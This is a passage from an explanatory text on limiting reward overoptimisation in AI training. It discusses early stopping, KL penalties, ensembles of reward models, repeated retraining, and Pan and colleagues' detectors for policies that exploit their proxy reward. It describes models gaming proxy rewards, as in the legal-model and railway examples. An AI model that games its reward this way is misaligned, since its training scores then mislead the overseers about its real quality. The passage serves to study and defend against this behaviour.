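*Early stopping* means ending training before the goal measure declines. If the curve is smooth, stopping too soon loses little of the gain. In the best-of-n example, choosing from 100 replies instead of 1,400 still gives 94 per cent of the maximum gain. But someone has to measure the goal to know roughly where the peak is, and the curve may not be smooth. The legal model's accuracy was already falling at the second check, and in Pan and colleagues' simulators a slightly larger network could turn a good policy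 into a bad one. If the goal measure falls at first and recovers later, early stopping would end training too soon.

Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiments, this KL penalty had about the same effect as early stopping. At any given distance from the starting policy, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold reward. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Aouad and colleagues provide a more principled way to set a limit on that distance, based on the amount of preference data.

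A limit on average distance can still allow a small, targeted change. The legal model's logged KL divergence was only about 0.007 when its accuracy reached 33 per cent, although the two papers may not calculate this figure in the same way. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) cites a paper called *Catastrophic Goodhart*, which argues that a KL penalty does not solve the problem when the proxy's errors are rare but very large. The cap in the railway example worked because it applied to each action separately and hanging up was rare in the log.

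Another approach is to train several reward models and combine their scores, for instance by using the lowest score for each reply. If one model scores a reply too highly, the others may not. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such ensembles reduced overoptimisation. The method works best against errors that differ between models. If the people who labelled the data all preferred longer replies, every model would learn that preference, and no way of combining the scores would remove it. Gao and colleagues mention that reward models may be substantially correlated.

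Designers can instead collect new judgements as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them, so that its training data includes the kinds of reply the policy now produces. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that k rounds of retraining add β × d × log k to the final gold reward. Going from one round to two therefore adds as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining slows overoptimisation but that each round brings a smaller gain. New judgements don't help if the people making them still miss the same fault.

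Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies without measuring the true reward, by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. Random guessing would rank a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one 50 per cent of the time. Each of their three detectors did so more than 80 per cent of the time on at least one task and less than 60 per cent of the time on another.
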